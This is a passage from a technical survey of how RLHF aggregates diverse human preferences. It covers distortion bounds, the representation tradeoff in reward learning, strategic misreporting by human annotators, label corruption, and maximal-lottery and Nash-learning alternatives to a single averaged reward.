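The 16.12% reduction in violations that the paper reports is the difference in percentage points between 17.51% and 1.39%, a relative reduction of about 92%. However, the paper appears to count violations on the same pairs used for fitting. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, much of the improvement could disappear on new statements. The 2.24% still gives a rough idea of how often an ordinary fit overrules a unanimous group, but only for a linear reward on fixed embeddings and groups of five.

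### What a richer representation can and cannot fix

If two answers have identical features, the reward model has to score them equally, even if every annotator prefers the same one. Adding features can separate them, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that it also exposes disagreements that no single score can fit.

Let p be the true win rate for a pair of answers, p̃ the average win rate over all pairs that look the same to the model, and q the model's prediction. Dong and colleagues show that the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly

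E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ q)].

The first term, the *embedding loss*, measures what the representation leaves out, and the second, the *agreement cost*, measures how badly the scores fit the win rates it keeps.

The two-to-one cycle among the painkiller answers illustrates the agreement cost and the embedding loss. Suppose the model has only one feature, which A and C share and B lacks. Because the model can't distinguish A from C, the win rates available to it average to 50% for every pair. Equal scores fit those rates perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is about 0.057 per comparison of two different answers. Adding a second feature that separates A from C lets the model distinguish all three answers, and the embedding loss falls to zero. The best scores are still equal, but they no longer fit the win rates, so the agreement cost rises to about 0.057.

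The total is the same in both cases. A representation that keeps all the old distinctions and adds new ones can always reproduce the old scores, so with complete data and an unrestricted final layer, the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise. The theorem behind the claimed tradeoff gives a lower bound for rewards whose gaps stay within a range, and that range changes with the representation.

Dong and colleagues also ran experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. A representation with more dimensions could in principle match that minimum, so the higher totals probably reflect how they fitted or estimated the rewards. They also prove that alternating between fitting the reward and updating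 the policy is not guaranteed to find the best balance.

The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer a coarse representation when preferences are unanimous. Hiding a Condorcet cycle makes the remaining win rates easier to fit but doesn't change how people disagree.

### Testing a reward model

Testing for unanimity violations requires pairs that several people have judged separately. If five annotators all prefer A, the share of the population that prefers A could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. With ten annotators the figure is 74%, and with 60 it is 95%. Five annotators will also all agree by chance on about 6% of pairs that split the population evenly. The Community Alignment prompts that many annotators judged are therefore a better starting point than datasets with one label per pair.

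The developer then counts how often the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, separately for training pairs and for pairs from held-out prompts. Reversals on training pairs suggest that the model lacks flexibility, that the loss gives more weight to other comparisons or that training stopped too early. Reversals only on held-out prompts point to poor generalization. If the model reverses none of 300 independent pairs, its true reversal rate on similar pairs is probably below 1%.

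The theory predicts failures on pairs of answers with similar features, which a test on ordinary pairs may miss. A developer can add such pairs by making one harmful edit to a good answer, such as changing a dose, and having a panel confirm that everyone prefers the original. For a model trained on principles, the equivalent is a pair in which one answer is better on every principle when each is judged separately. The test should also record the size of the reward gap whenever the worse answer scores higher. With λ = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the ratio of the worse answer's probability to the better one's by almost 150 from its value in the reference policy.

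If the model fails, the developer can help find the cause by using a linear program to check whether any weights on the model's last-layer features rank all the unanimous pairs correctly. If none do, the features are inadequate, and reweighting the comparisons can't repair the final layer. If some do, the features are good enough for those pairs, and the developer can try giving unanimous pairs more weight or rebalancing the comparisons.

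## What comparisons cannot reveal about a population

A reward could satisfy unanimity, follow every majority and still favour an answer that does people little good. Annotators report which answer they prefer but not how much they prefer it, which a developer can only infer. Even exact win rates for every pair therefore don't determine which answer has the highest *average welfare*, the mean utility across the population.

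### Equal votes, unequal gains

Suppose each person's utility from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with η = 5. A person who gains 1 from getting y instead of y′ chooses y 99.3% of the time, and a person who loses 0.2 chooses it 26.9% of the time. If 31.9% of people gain 1 and the other 68.1% lose 0.2, the win rate of y is

0.319·0.993 + 0.681·0.269 = 0.50.

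The win rate of y would also be 50% if everyone were indifferent. But in the first population, y gives people 0.18 more utility on average, since 0.319 − 0.681·0.2 ≈ 0.18.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A gain of 1 is five times as large as a gain of 0.2, but it moves a person's probability of choosing y only about twice as far from one half, so votes undercount strong preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that the problem arises whenever choice probabilities depend nonlinearly on utility gaps, including when people always pick the answer they value more.

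At η = 5, an even split is compatible with any average difference in welfare from −0.21 to 0.21. An answer can win 63% of the vote without raising average welfare, for instance if 74% of people gain 0.35 from it and 26% lose 1. This can happen with up to 53% of the vote at η = 2 and up to 74% at η = 10. A developer who collects thousands of labels to confirm a 52% majority may therefore learn very little about which answer is better on average.

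### How much welfare a method can lose

A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the method achieves, so a method with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half of what was possible. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) adapts this measure from voting theory to RLHF. In the paper's model, people with different utilities compare answers to a single prompt, and all choose with the same η. The developer draws both answers in a pair independently from the same source. The number of people is unlimited, so more data cannot reduce the loss of welfare.

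If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2)·(1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.5 at η = 5. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues use a population like the one above, but with many answers. Answer A is worth 1 to a minority and nothing to anyone else. All the other answers are worth a small amount ε to the majority and nothing to the minority. The sizes of the groups make every vote an even split, so the labels are coin flips, whichever answer plays the part of A. With m answers, any method gives at least one of them no more than 1/m of the time, and that one may be A.

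For ε = 0.2, A's average welfare is 0.319 and every other answer's is 0.136, a ratio of 2.3. The loss approaches the bound as ε shrinks and the number of answers grows. Getting close to the bound requires many answers, because with only two, a random choice would achieve 71% of the best average welfare in this example.

The table gives the bound for several values of η. The last two columns apply to RLHF without a KL limit, whose exact distortion is unknown.

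| η | How often people choose the best possible answer over the worst | Lower bound for any method | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 8.0 | 25.0 |

For large η, RLHF's distortion is at least about η and at most of order η². The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because their errors carry information about how strong their preferences are. Someone who barely prefers an answer sometimes picks the other one, while a perfectly consistent person always picks the preferred answer, however slight the preference. In the classical theory, where voters make no errors, the Borda count has infinite distortion, and even the best randomized rule's distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of alternatives.

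### Bounding the curve with straight lines

If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with utility, average votes would reveal average utilities. The proofs therefore enclose the logistic curve between straight lines. For a utility gap between 0 and 1, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope η/4, and above the chord that joins its values at 0 and 1, which has slope σ(η) − ½. For negative gaps the two lines change places. Because utilities are never negative, it follows that

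σ(η(u(y) − u(y′))) − ½ ≤ (η/4)·u(y) − (σ(η) − ½)·u(y′).

This holds for each person, so it also holds on average. Write p for the win rate of y against y′ and W for average welfare. At η = 5,

p − ½ ≤ 1.25·W(y) − 0.493·W(y′).

If y wins at least half the vote, the left side is nonnegative, so W(y′) is at most 1.25/0.493 ≈ 2.53 times W(y). An answer that at least ties another in a vote therefore provides at least 39% of the other answer's average welfare. The ratio of the two slopes equals the lower bound above.

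This gives a guarantee for Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains towards a policy that at least ties every other permitted policy in an average vote. One of the permitted policies has the highest average welfare, so NLHF's distortion is at most 2.53 at η = 5. No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per person. NLHF's guarantee holds for every reference policy, KL limit and choice of comparison pairs. With a KL penalty instead of a limit, it holds against all policies that are no further from the reference policy than the trained policy is.

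RLHF without a KL limit always returns the answer with the highest Borda score. That answer may lose a direct vote against the best answer, so the argument needs two steps. First, the Borda winner gets at least half the votes against the comparison set, so the set's average welfare is at most 2.53 times the winner's. Second, the winner does at least as well against the set as the best answer does, which multiplies the bound by another 2.53 and gives the upper bound of 6.4.

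The next population shows how RLHF can do worse than the general lower bound. The entries are utilities.

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 8.6% | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 80.2% | 0 | 0 | 0.0525 |
| Average | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.046 |

At η = 5, A ties with B and beats C by 54% to 46%, while C beats B by 50.2% to 49.8%. If B makes up more than 95% of the comparison set, C has the highest Borda score because its narrow lead over B outweighs its loss to A, even though A's average welfare is 3.3 times C's. Gölz and colleagues prove that this ratio reaches 3.5 in more extreme versions of the example.

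### What a KL limit changes

Developers keep the policy close to the reference policy, which can make RLHF's distortion much larger. Distortion is then measured against the best policy within the same KL divergence of the reference policy. Suppose 97.5% of people value answer C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 2.5% value B at 1 and the rest at 0. At η = 5, 71% of votes favour A over B, and A's average welfare is 7.8 times B's. But if nearly all the compared answers are C, the fitted rewards of A and B depend mostly on how each does against C. B wins 3.1% of its votes against C and A wins 3.0%, so the fitted reward ranks B above A.

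Without a KL limit this mistake would be harmless, because C has both the highest reward and the highest average welfare. But if the reference policy gives A and B about equally often and C almost never, a moderate KL limit lets training shift probability between A and B while keeping C rare. RLHF then gives B almost every time, although the best permitted policy would give A. At η = 10, a minority of 0.06% is enough to put B ahead, and average welfare is then lower by a factor of more than 300.

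Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in such cases grows exponentially with η. DPO has the same distortion because it reaches the same policy in their model. If the developer doesn't choose the two answers in a pair independently, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large for any η. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, which ranks models with the same Bradley–Terry fit and shows visitors new and highly ranked models more often.

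The exponential loss depends on C being common in the comparisons and rare under the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared answers are distributed as under the reference policy. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, answer that question for RLHF with reward clipping, which caps the fitted rewards. In what they call a representative regime of KL regularization, the distortion is of order η·B, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference policy. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

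Adding good answers that the reference policy rarely gives, as advised earlier, improves coverage but increases the mismatch. The logarithm keeps this drawback moderate, since an answer that is 20 times as common in the comparisons as under the reference policy has a log ratio of only about 3.

### Worst cases and typical ones

All these bounds are for the worst-case population, and RLHF's exponential loss also requires an unfavourable comparison set and reference policy. A distortion of 2.5 means that users of a trained model could get as little as 40% of the possible welfare, not that they typically do. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, a person would choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. This corresponds to η ≈ 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34 for NLHF, which they consider quite reasonable as a worst-case guarantee. In their lay summary of *Distortion of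 AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko and colleagues conclude that RLHF does not usually fail simply because users differ, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

These conclusions come from theorems. Measuring the distortion of a deployed model would require its users' utilities on a common scale, which comparisons do not reveal. How consistently people choose gives a rough indication of the distortion. In the ten-person repeat test described earlier, people made their usual choice about 80% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of about 1.4/η. If no two answers to a prompt differed by more than that for anyone, the general lower bound on distortion would be only 1.16. Some pairs of answers differ far more, such as those recommending a safe and a dangerous dose of a drug, but for ordinary differences in style the loss may well be small.

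The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 1 to every utility in the first example with many answers would not change anyone's choices, but it would reduce the ratio from 2.3 to 1.2. A distortion bound is therefore most informative when the worst answers have almost no value to the people who get them.

### Indifferent and polarized populations

There are possible goals other than maximizing average welfare. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one answer has a utility of 2 for everyone, while another has a utility of 3 for half the population and 1 for the other half. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would prefer the first answer, and so would someone who maximizes *Nash welfare*, the product of people's utilities.

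One comparison per person cannot support that choice, because this population's vote splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent between the two answers. Halpern and colleagues report that two papers prove this obstacle remains even if every person's utility is a weighted sum of known features (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026; Ge, Halpern, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026).

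Asking the same people to judge the pair again helps. The table gives the share who choose y every time, at η = 5, if the noise in each judgement is independent.

| Population | Average gain from y | One judgement | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Half gain 1, half lose 1 | 0 | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| 31.9% gain 1, 68.1% lose 0.2 | 0.18 | 50% | 36% | 33% |
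| 68.1% gain 0.2, 31.9% lose 1 | −0.18 | 50% | 36% | 27% |

Two judgements from each person distinguish indifference from polarization. They cannot show which side feels more strongly, because the last two populations differ only in that y and y′ are swapped, and they give the same results. A third judgement distinguishes these two populations, and about 450 people would usually be enough to detect the difference. But if people remember their first choice and repeat it, every figure in the last three columns is 50%.

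### Asking more of each person

Asking someone to compare two different pairs can reveal more than repeating the same comparison, if the same tastes determine both choices. According to Halpern and colleagues, two groups use this fact. Chidambaram and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry choices, while Ge and her co-authors assume that people always choose the answer they value more. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of types in the population, and a developer could then optimize any measure of welfare. Both results require utilities to be linear in the features, so they may fail if the features omit something people care about.

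Another option is to ask people for the best of three answers, which reveals their first choices, information that pairwise win rates leave out. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2026) show that in a model with unobserved utilities, moving from pairs to best-of-three questions makes it possible to identify essentially the entire distribution of preferences. This result also depends on structural conditions.

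The survey also cites two 2026 papers by Echenique and colleagues on response times, which can indicate how strongly someone prefers an answer. Using response times this way requires a model of how preference strength affects speed. A quick choice may reflect a strong preference or a careless click, and a slow one may only mean that the answers were long.

The extra information helps only if the aggregation method uses it. Gölz and colleagues show that even with two or more comparisons per person, the same lower bound applies to any rule that chooses a *Condorcet loser*, an answer that loses a majority vote against every other answer, no more than 1/m of the time. The Borda count and NLHF are both such rules. If the minority in the first example shrinks from 31.9% to 31%, y gets 49.3% of the vote, but choosing it still raises average welfare by 0.17. A method that maximizes average welfare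 must then choose y against the majority, and a developer who never overrules a majority gives up that gain.

Comparing one person's utilities with another's is harder, because choices cannot separate utility from η. A person with η = 10 and a utility gap of 0.2 behaves exactly like one with η = 5 and a gap of 0.4, however many comparisons they make. In the theory, everyone has the same η, which removes this ambiguity. If people differ in how carefully they choose, a method that treats reliable choices as strong preferences will give careful people more influence.

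### What to record

Developers should store a pseudonymous identifier for every annotator, since it takes almost no space and they usually cannot reconstruct it once discarded. They should keep the individual labels even when they train on majority labels. They should also record where each answer came from and how probable it was under the reference policy, so that they can check for the mismatch behind RLHF's largest losses.

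It makes sense to reserve the more expensive questions for pairs where the vote is close and the stakes are high. A few hundred people could judge each of these pairs three times, days apart, and also pick the best answer from a set of three that includes the pair. An option to report no preference would identify indifferent people more directly, if they use it. Response times are worth storing along with answer lengths.

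Annotators can also report how strongly they prefer an answer, as they did for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so a developer could show everyone the same few reference pairs and rescale each person's ratings so that their ratings of those pairs match. This assumes that the difference within each reference pair matters about equally to everyone. It also assumes that annotators report honestly, but they have a reason to exaggerate once strong ratings count for more.

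## Annotators who misreport their preferences

When ratings are averaged, an annotator can shift the average further by giving a more extreme rating. Choosing between two answers leaves less room for exaggeration, but an annotator who cares how the trained model behaves can still gain by misreporting which answer they prefer.

### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose three annotators say how detailed a chatbot's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideals are 2, 3 and 7, and each is less satisfied the further the chatbot is from their ideal. If all three report honestly and the developer takes the mean, the chatbot ends up at 4. The third annotator can raise that to 5 by reporting 10. The other two then do best to report 0, which brings the mean down to 3.3. The third annotator is now worse off than if everyone had been honest, but would be worse off still by reporting 7. The developer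 also can't work out the annotators' ideals, because many different sets of ideals could lead to reports of 0, 0 and 10.

If the developer takes the median, honest reports give 3. The third annotator gains nothing by reporting 10, because the median stays at 3, and a report below 3 could only move the median further from the score they want. The median is *strategyproof*, meaning that no annotator can gain by lying, whatever the others report. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) traces the result to the economist Hervé Moulin and notes that even annotators who coordinate their lies cannot all gain.

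The argument requires *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each person has one ideal point and likes an option less the further it lies from that point on either side. The median also does not depend on how far the ideals on each side are from it, so it would still be 3 if the third annotator's ideal were 10.

### Lying about a third answer

Annotators who compare answers can't report a 10, but they can lie about an answer they don't expect to win. In the earlier example, three annotators rank the answers A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. If one of the three claims to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls from 70% to 60%, the same as A's, so A and B get equal rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that the Borda count creates this kind of incentive.

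The lie's effect depends on how strongly the developer optimizes. The table shows the policy's answers, assuming the reference policy gives all three equally often.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, honest | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| λ = 1, one lie | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| λ = 0.1, honest | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| λ = 0.1, one lie | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With λ = 1, the lie also makes the annotator's least favourite answer, C, more common. The annotator gains from lying only if their value for B is less than about a third of the way from their value for C to their value for A. With λ = 0.1, C almost never appears, so practically any annotator with this ranking gains from lying.

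### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voting rules in general have this weakness. If a rule picks one winner from voters' rankings, at least three alternatives can win, and voters may hold any ranking, then the rule is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. In a dictatorship, one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the alternatives that can win. A rule is open to manipulation if, for some combination of rankings, a voter does better by misreporting.

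Training a model easily satisfies the condition about three alternatives. It less clearly satisfies the condition that annotators may hold any ranking, since nobody would rank an answer recommending a lethal dose first. But the theorem still applies to any three harmless answers that people might rank in any order, if each of them can win. A trained policy gives different answers with different probabilities instead of picking a single winner. Gibbard later extended the theorem to such lotteries, showing that a strategyproof rule must choose at random among simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter or only ever chooses between two fixed alternatives.

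The theorem guarantees only that in some situation an annotator benefits from lying. An annotator who sees a few dozen pairs, and doesn't know how others voted or which λ the developer will use, may be unable to work out which lie would help. The annotator also has to care about the outcome to have a reason to lie.

### What honesty costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to RLHF. In its model, k labelers each judge n fixed pairs of answers. Labeler i values answers by a weighted sum of d known features, with weights θᵢ, and wants the trained policy to score well by those weights. A dishonest labeler judges the pairs as if they had different weights. The developer wants to maximize the labelers' average welfare.

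Existing methods can be manipulated even when the developer fits a separate reward for each labeler. Suppose one labeler cares only about detail and another only about caution. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. With honest reports, A wins with a total reward of 1 against 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, A's reported total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so B wins. That labeler's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the true average reward across both labelers falls from 0.5 to 0.375. A similar example works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler.

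In the worst case, one dishonest labeler among k can destroy almost all the achievable welfare. In the construction that shows this, the labeler reports a weight vector k − 1 times as long as anyone else's. A longer vector means more consistent choices in a Bradley–Terry model, so labelers can exaggerate by always picking an answer they would honestly pick 70% of the time. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length would block this construction, but the lie about caution would still work.

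A strategyproof method avoids such losses, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers it achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, however much data it has. With about 40 labelers, as InstructGPT had, that is about 1/40. In the proof, every answer has its own feature, so linear rewards can express any ranking and the training method acts as a voting rule. If the rule is a dictatorship, suppose the dictator values answer A at 1 and B at slightly less, while everyone else values B at nearly 1 and A at almost nothing. The rule picks A, and average welfare is about 1/k instead of nearly 1. If the rule only ever chooses between two fixed answers, some populations find both worthless.

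### A median of rewards

To get around this bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. Each feature then becomes a separate vote on whether the model should show more or less of it, and only the sign of the combined weight matters. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. Fit a weight vector to each labeler's own comparisons by maximum likelihood, and surround it with the set of weights that are consistent with those comparisons.
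2. Take the median of the labelers' weights separately for each feature, for every combination of weights from these sets.
3. Choose the policy whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

Honesty would always be a labeler's best strategy if the developer knew the reported weights exactly. With estimated weights, it is only approximately best, because an estimation error can flip the sign of a median. With high probability, a labeler can gain at most on the order of κᵢ√(d/n) by lying. The factor κᵢ measures how well the labeler's comparisons cover the answers of every possible policy, not just the best one, because a lie could push training towards any of the others.

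If labelers are honest, the policy's shortfall in average welfare is at most of order

√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)·κ*,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where κ* is the coverage factor for the best policy. The same bound holds if they follow any strategy that is never worse than the alternatives.

The first term depends on a claim that the median of the labelers' weights approaches their mean as k grows. The proof assumes only that extreme weights are rare, which is not enough. Suppose two thirds of labelers give formality a weight of −1 and one third give it +5. The mean is +1, so a formal style maximizes average welfare, but the median is −1 and the algorithm chooses an informal style, however many labelers there are. The claim holds if the weights are distributed symmetrically.

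With ten features, 100 labelers and constants of 1, reducing the second term to 0.1 takes ten million comparisons from each labeler. The factor k may be an artifact of the proof, which adds up all the labelers' errors, because the median of a feature's weights cannot move further than the largest error in any of them. The assumption of independent features also looks doubtful for text, since a very short answer can't contain many facts. The March 2025 version of the paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how the algorithm would perform on real preferences.

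### Votes on separate choices

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that chooses between two given answers at a time. A rule is strategyproof here if it decides each pair by votes that count only which answer a person prefers, and if more votes for an answer never make it less likely to be chosen. One such rule decides each pair as a randomly drawn annotator would, and a single trained model can reproduce that rule's average effect on everyone's welfare.

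They also prove that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof if annotators make no errors and the training pairs match those the model will be given. Misreporting helped in the example with A, B and C because the developer used the reward to pick from all the answers. In this result, the model is given one pair at a time and chooses with the probabilities its reward implies, so an annotator who falsely claims to prefer C to B loses more on choices between those two than they gain elsewhere.

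The random-annotator rule can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a small group has a strong preference and everyone else weakly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses on data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 Community Alignment annotators. These results measure how much welfare the rule loses, not whether anyone in the datasets misreported.

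### Paying for honest answers

Developers can also use money to encourage honest reporting. Park and colleagues have labelers use a set of probabilities to report how much they like each answer, and charge them so that honest reporting is their best strategy, as in some auctions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction, which uses payments to elicit honest judgements when there is no correct answer to check.

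If the truth becomes known later, the developer can give more weight to annotators who turn out to be right. Hao and Duan prove that, under their version of this method, honesty is optimal and the average loss relative to following the most accurate annotator shrinks to zero over time. The median's average relative loss does not shrink to zero, because the median never gives that annotator full weight. Their main example is traffic reports, which road sensors can confirm, but no similar check exists for whether a joke is funny.

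### Careless and corrupted labels

Random mistakes do less harm than errors that all favour one answer. If annotators pick the wrong answer 10% of the time at random, a 70–30 split becomes 66–34. Every win rate moves towards 50% by the same proportion, so the Borda order stays the same, and collecting about 1.6 times as many labels restores the lost precision. If the errors all favour one answer, getting 3% of labels wrong can turn a 52% majority into a 49% minority.

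*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) covers this worse case by letting an adversary alter a share ε of the data. It proves that with at least d/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features, the error in the reward fit is nearly proportional to ε. For 1,000 features and 5% corruption, that is 400,000 comparisons. With fewer, random error is likely to be a bigger problem than the corruption.

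Robust methods need some assumption about the corruption. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives the learner an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, which a real developer would have to guess. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) adds a separate offset to each label to absorb the annotator's error or bias. But an honest minority preference can look just like an error. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) found substantial noise in HH, and removing the labels it identified as wrong improved the trained models. Since HH has one annotator per prompt, some of those labels may have been sincere.

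In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of HH's labels and trained two kinds of reward model on the result. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% corruption for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. Random errors should cause much of this shrinkage. Accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, so a developer who tracks accuracy alone could easily miss the problem.

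Errors on close pairs did the most damage. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model's preference flipped on 40% of pairs when the swaps were concentrated on the closest pairs, and on 23% when they were concentrated on the clearest ones. This matters because careless annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. At 50% corruption the picks were no better than random, even though the corrupted model's scores for them rose with the number of candidates. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the answers, so the test measures how far the picks depart from those labels, not from what people would prefer.

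Corruption can also come from the developer's own software. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed until someone inspected the data by hand months after release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Annotators may not catch such errors either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 paid participants had to justify choices that the software had secretly swapped, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

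### Whether annotators actually lie

The incentive to misreport has been proved, but misreporting has hardly been observed in RLHF. Kleine Buening and colleagues give hypothetical examples, and Park and colleagues mention extreme ratings on review sites without giving data. Hao and Duan cite studies of other settings. Many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, falsely claimed experience or devices that would qualify them for better-paid work. Weather forecasters have exaggerated the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence. None of this shows annotators lying about which answer they prefer in order to steer a model. However, such lies would be hard to detect in datasets with one anonymous label per pair, so the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring.

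Contractors have little reason to care how the finished model behaves, but they do want to save effort and pass quality checks. If a company pays for agreement with other annotators, someone with an unusual opinion earns more by reporting the usual one, which hides real disagreement. Stanford's chapter describes a peer-grading scheme in which students who gave everyone 80% received an accuracy score of 96%. Workers can also copy AI suggestions, and research cited in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that this makes accuracy bonuses prohibitively expensive as the suggestions improve. Each annotator also has more influence when the pool is small. WebGPT's five busiest contractors each cast roughly a tenth of the votes.

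Feedback from ordinary users is more exposed to misreporting because they choose whether to take part, nobody vets them, and some have a stake in the result. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model and trusting those who prefer the stronger model's answers. This catches careless clicking, but it penalizes anyone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style. A strategic user could also pass by answering honestly only when the better answer is obvious.

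Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena are probably the most exposed to misreporting, since companies have a commercial interest in how their models rank. Open consultations on a model's principles are nearly as exposed, because participants know that their answers may shape the model's behaviour and organized groups can encourage supporters to join. Inviting a random sample of the public makes organized recruitment much harder, since groups can't choose who is invited, but invitees can still exaggerate.

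## Alternatives to a single averaged reward

Strong optimization against a single reward gives everyone the highest-scoring answer. A different loss, like those of An and colleagues, can change which answer scores highest, but the others still almost disappear. A developer who wants a different outcome can train on win rates directly, protect particular groups, keep several rewards or adapt the model to each user. These options serve different goals and need different information.

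| Goal | Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority support | Nash learning from human feedback | Win rates between answers |
| The worst-off group | MaxMin-RLHF | A reward for each group, on a common scale |
| Influence in proportion to numbers | Population-proportional alignment | The share of people who favour each answer |
| A good result for every named group | Groupwise learning | Each user's group memberships |
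| Keeping the split in opinion | An ensemble of rewards | Win rates between answers |
| Individual taste | Personal models | Comparisons from each user |

### One policy trained on win rates

A *maximal lottery* picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other choice, fixed or random, beats it on average in pairwise votes. The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues argue that maximal lotteries should replace the Borda count as the target for training language models.

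The margin of answer y over answer z is the share of voters who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. The lottery must have an average margin of at least zero over each individual answer. Its average margin over any random mixture of answers is then also at least zero, because this is an average of its margins over individual answers.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. In the example where three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, the lottery picks A, whereas RLHF favours B.

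When majority preferences among three answers form a cycle, the lottery gives each answer a positive probability. In the painkiller example, suppose the groups now differ in size, with 45% of people ranking the answers A, B, C, 30% ranking them B, C, A, and 25% ranking them C, A, B. A then beats B by 70% to 30%, B beats C by 75% to 25%, and C beats A by 55% to 45%, so the margins are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. For the lottery to tie with B, 0.4·p(A) must equal 0.5·p(C). For it to tie with C, 0.5·p(B) must equal 0.1·p(A). The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore 50%, 10% and 40%.

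| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rank it first | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| RLHF with strong optimization | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets a high probability because B, the answer that beats it, loses heavily to A.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that maximal lotteries are the only random rule that satisfies suitably adapted versions of Arrow's conditions. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change how often the lottery picks that answer or one of its copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are more troublesome. Suppose the lottery picks A 50% of the time. If 51% of people prefer a light rewording of A to A itself, and the two do equally well against B and C, the rewording takes all of A's 50%. Users would hardly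 notice this change, but the same effect means that a tiny difference in opinion can remove an answer completely.

### Training by self-play

A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to write out the margin between every pair. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), introduced by Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, approximates the lottery by training. The developer first fits a network that takes two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, this network can represent cyclic preferences. The policy and an opponent then each produce an answer, and the policy receives its predicted win rate as its reward. The opponents are versions of the policy from during training.

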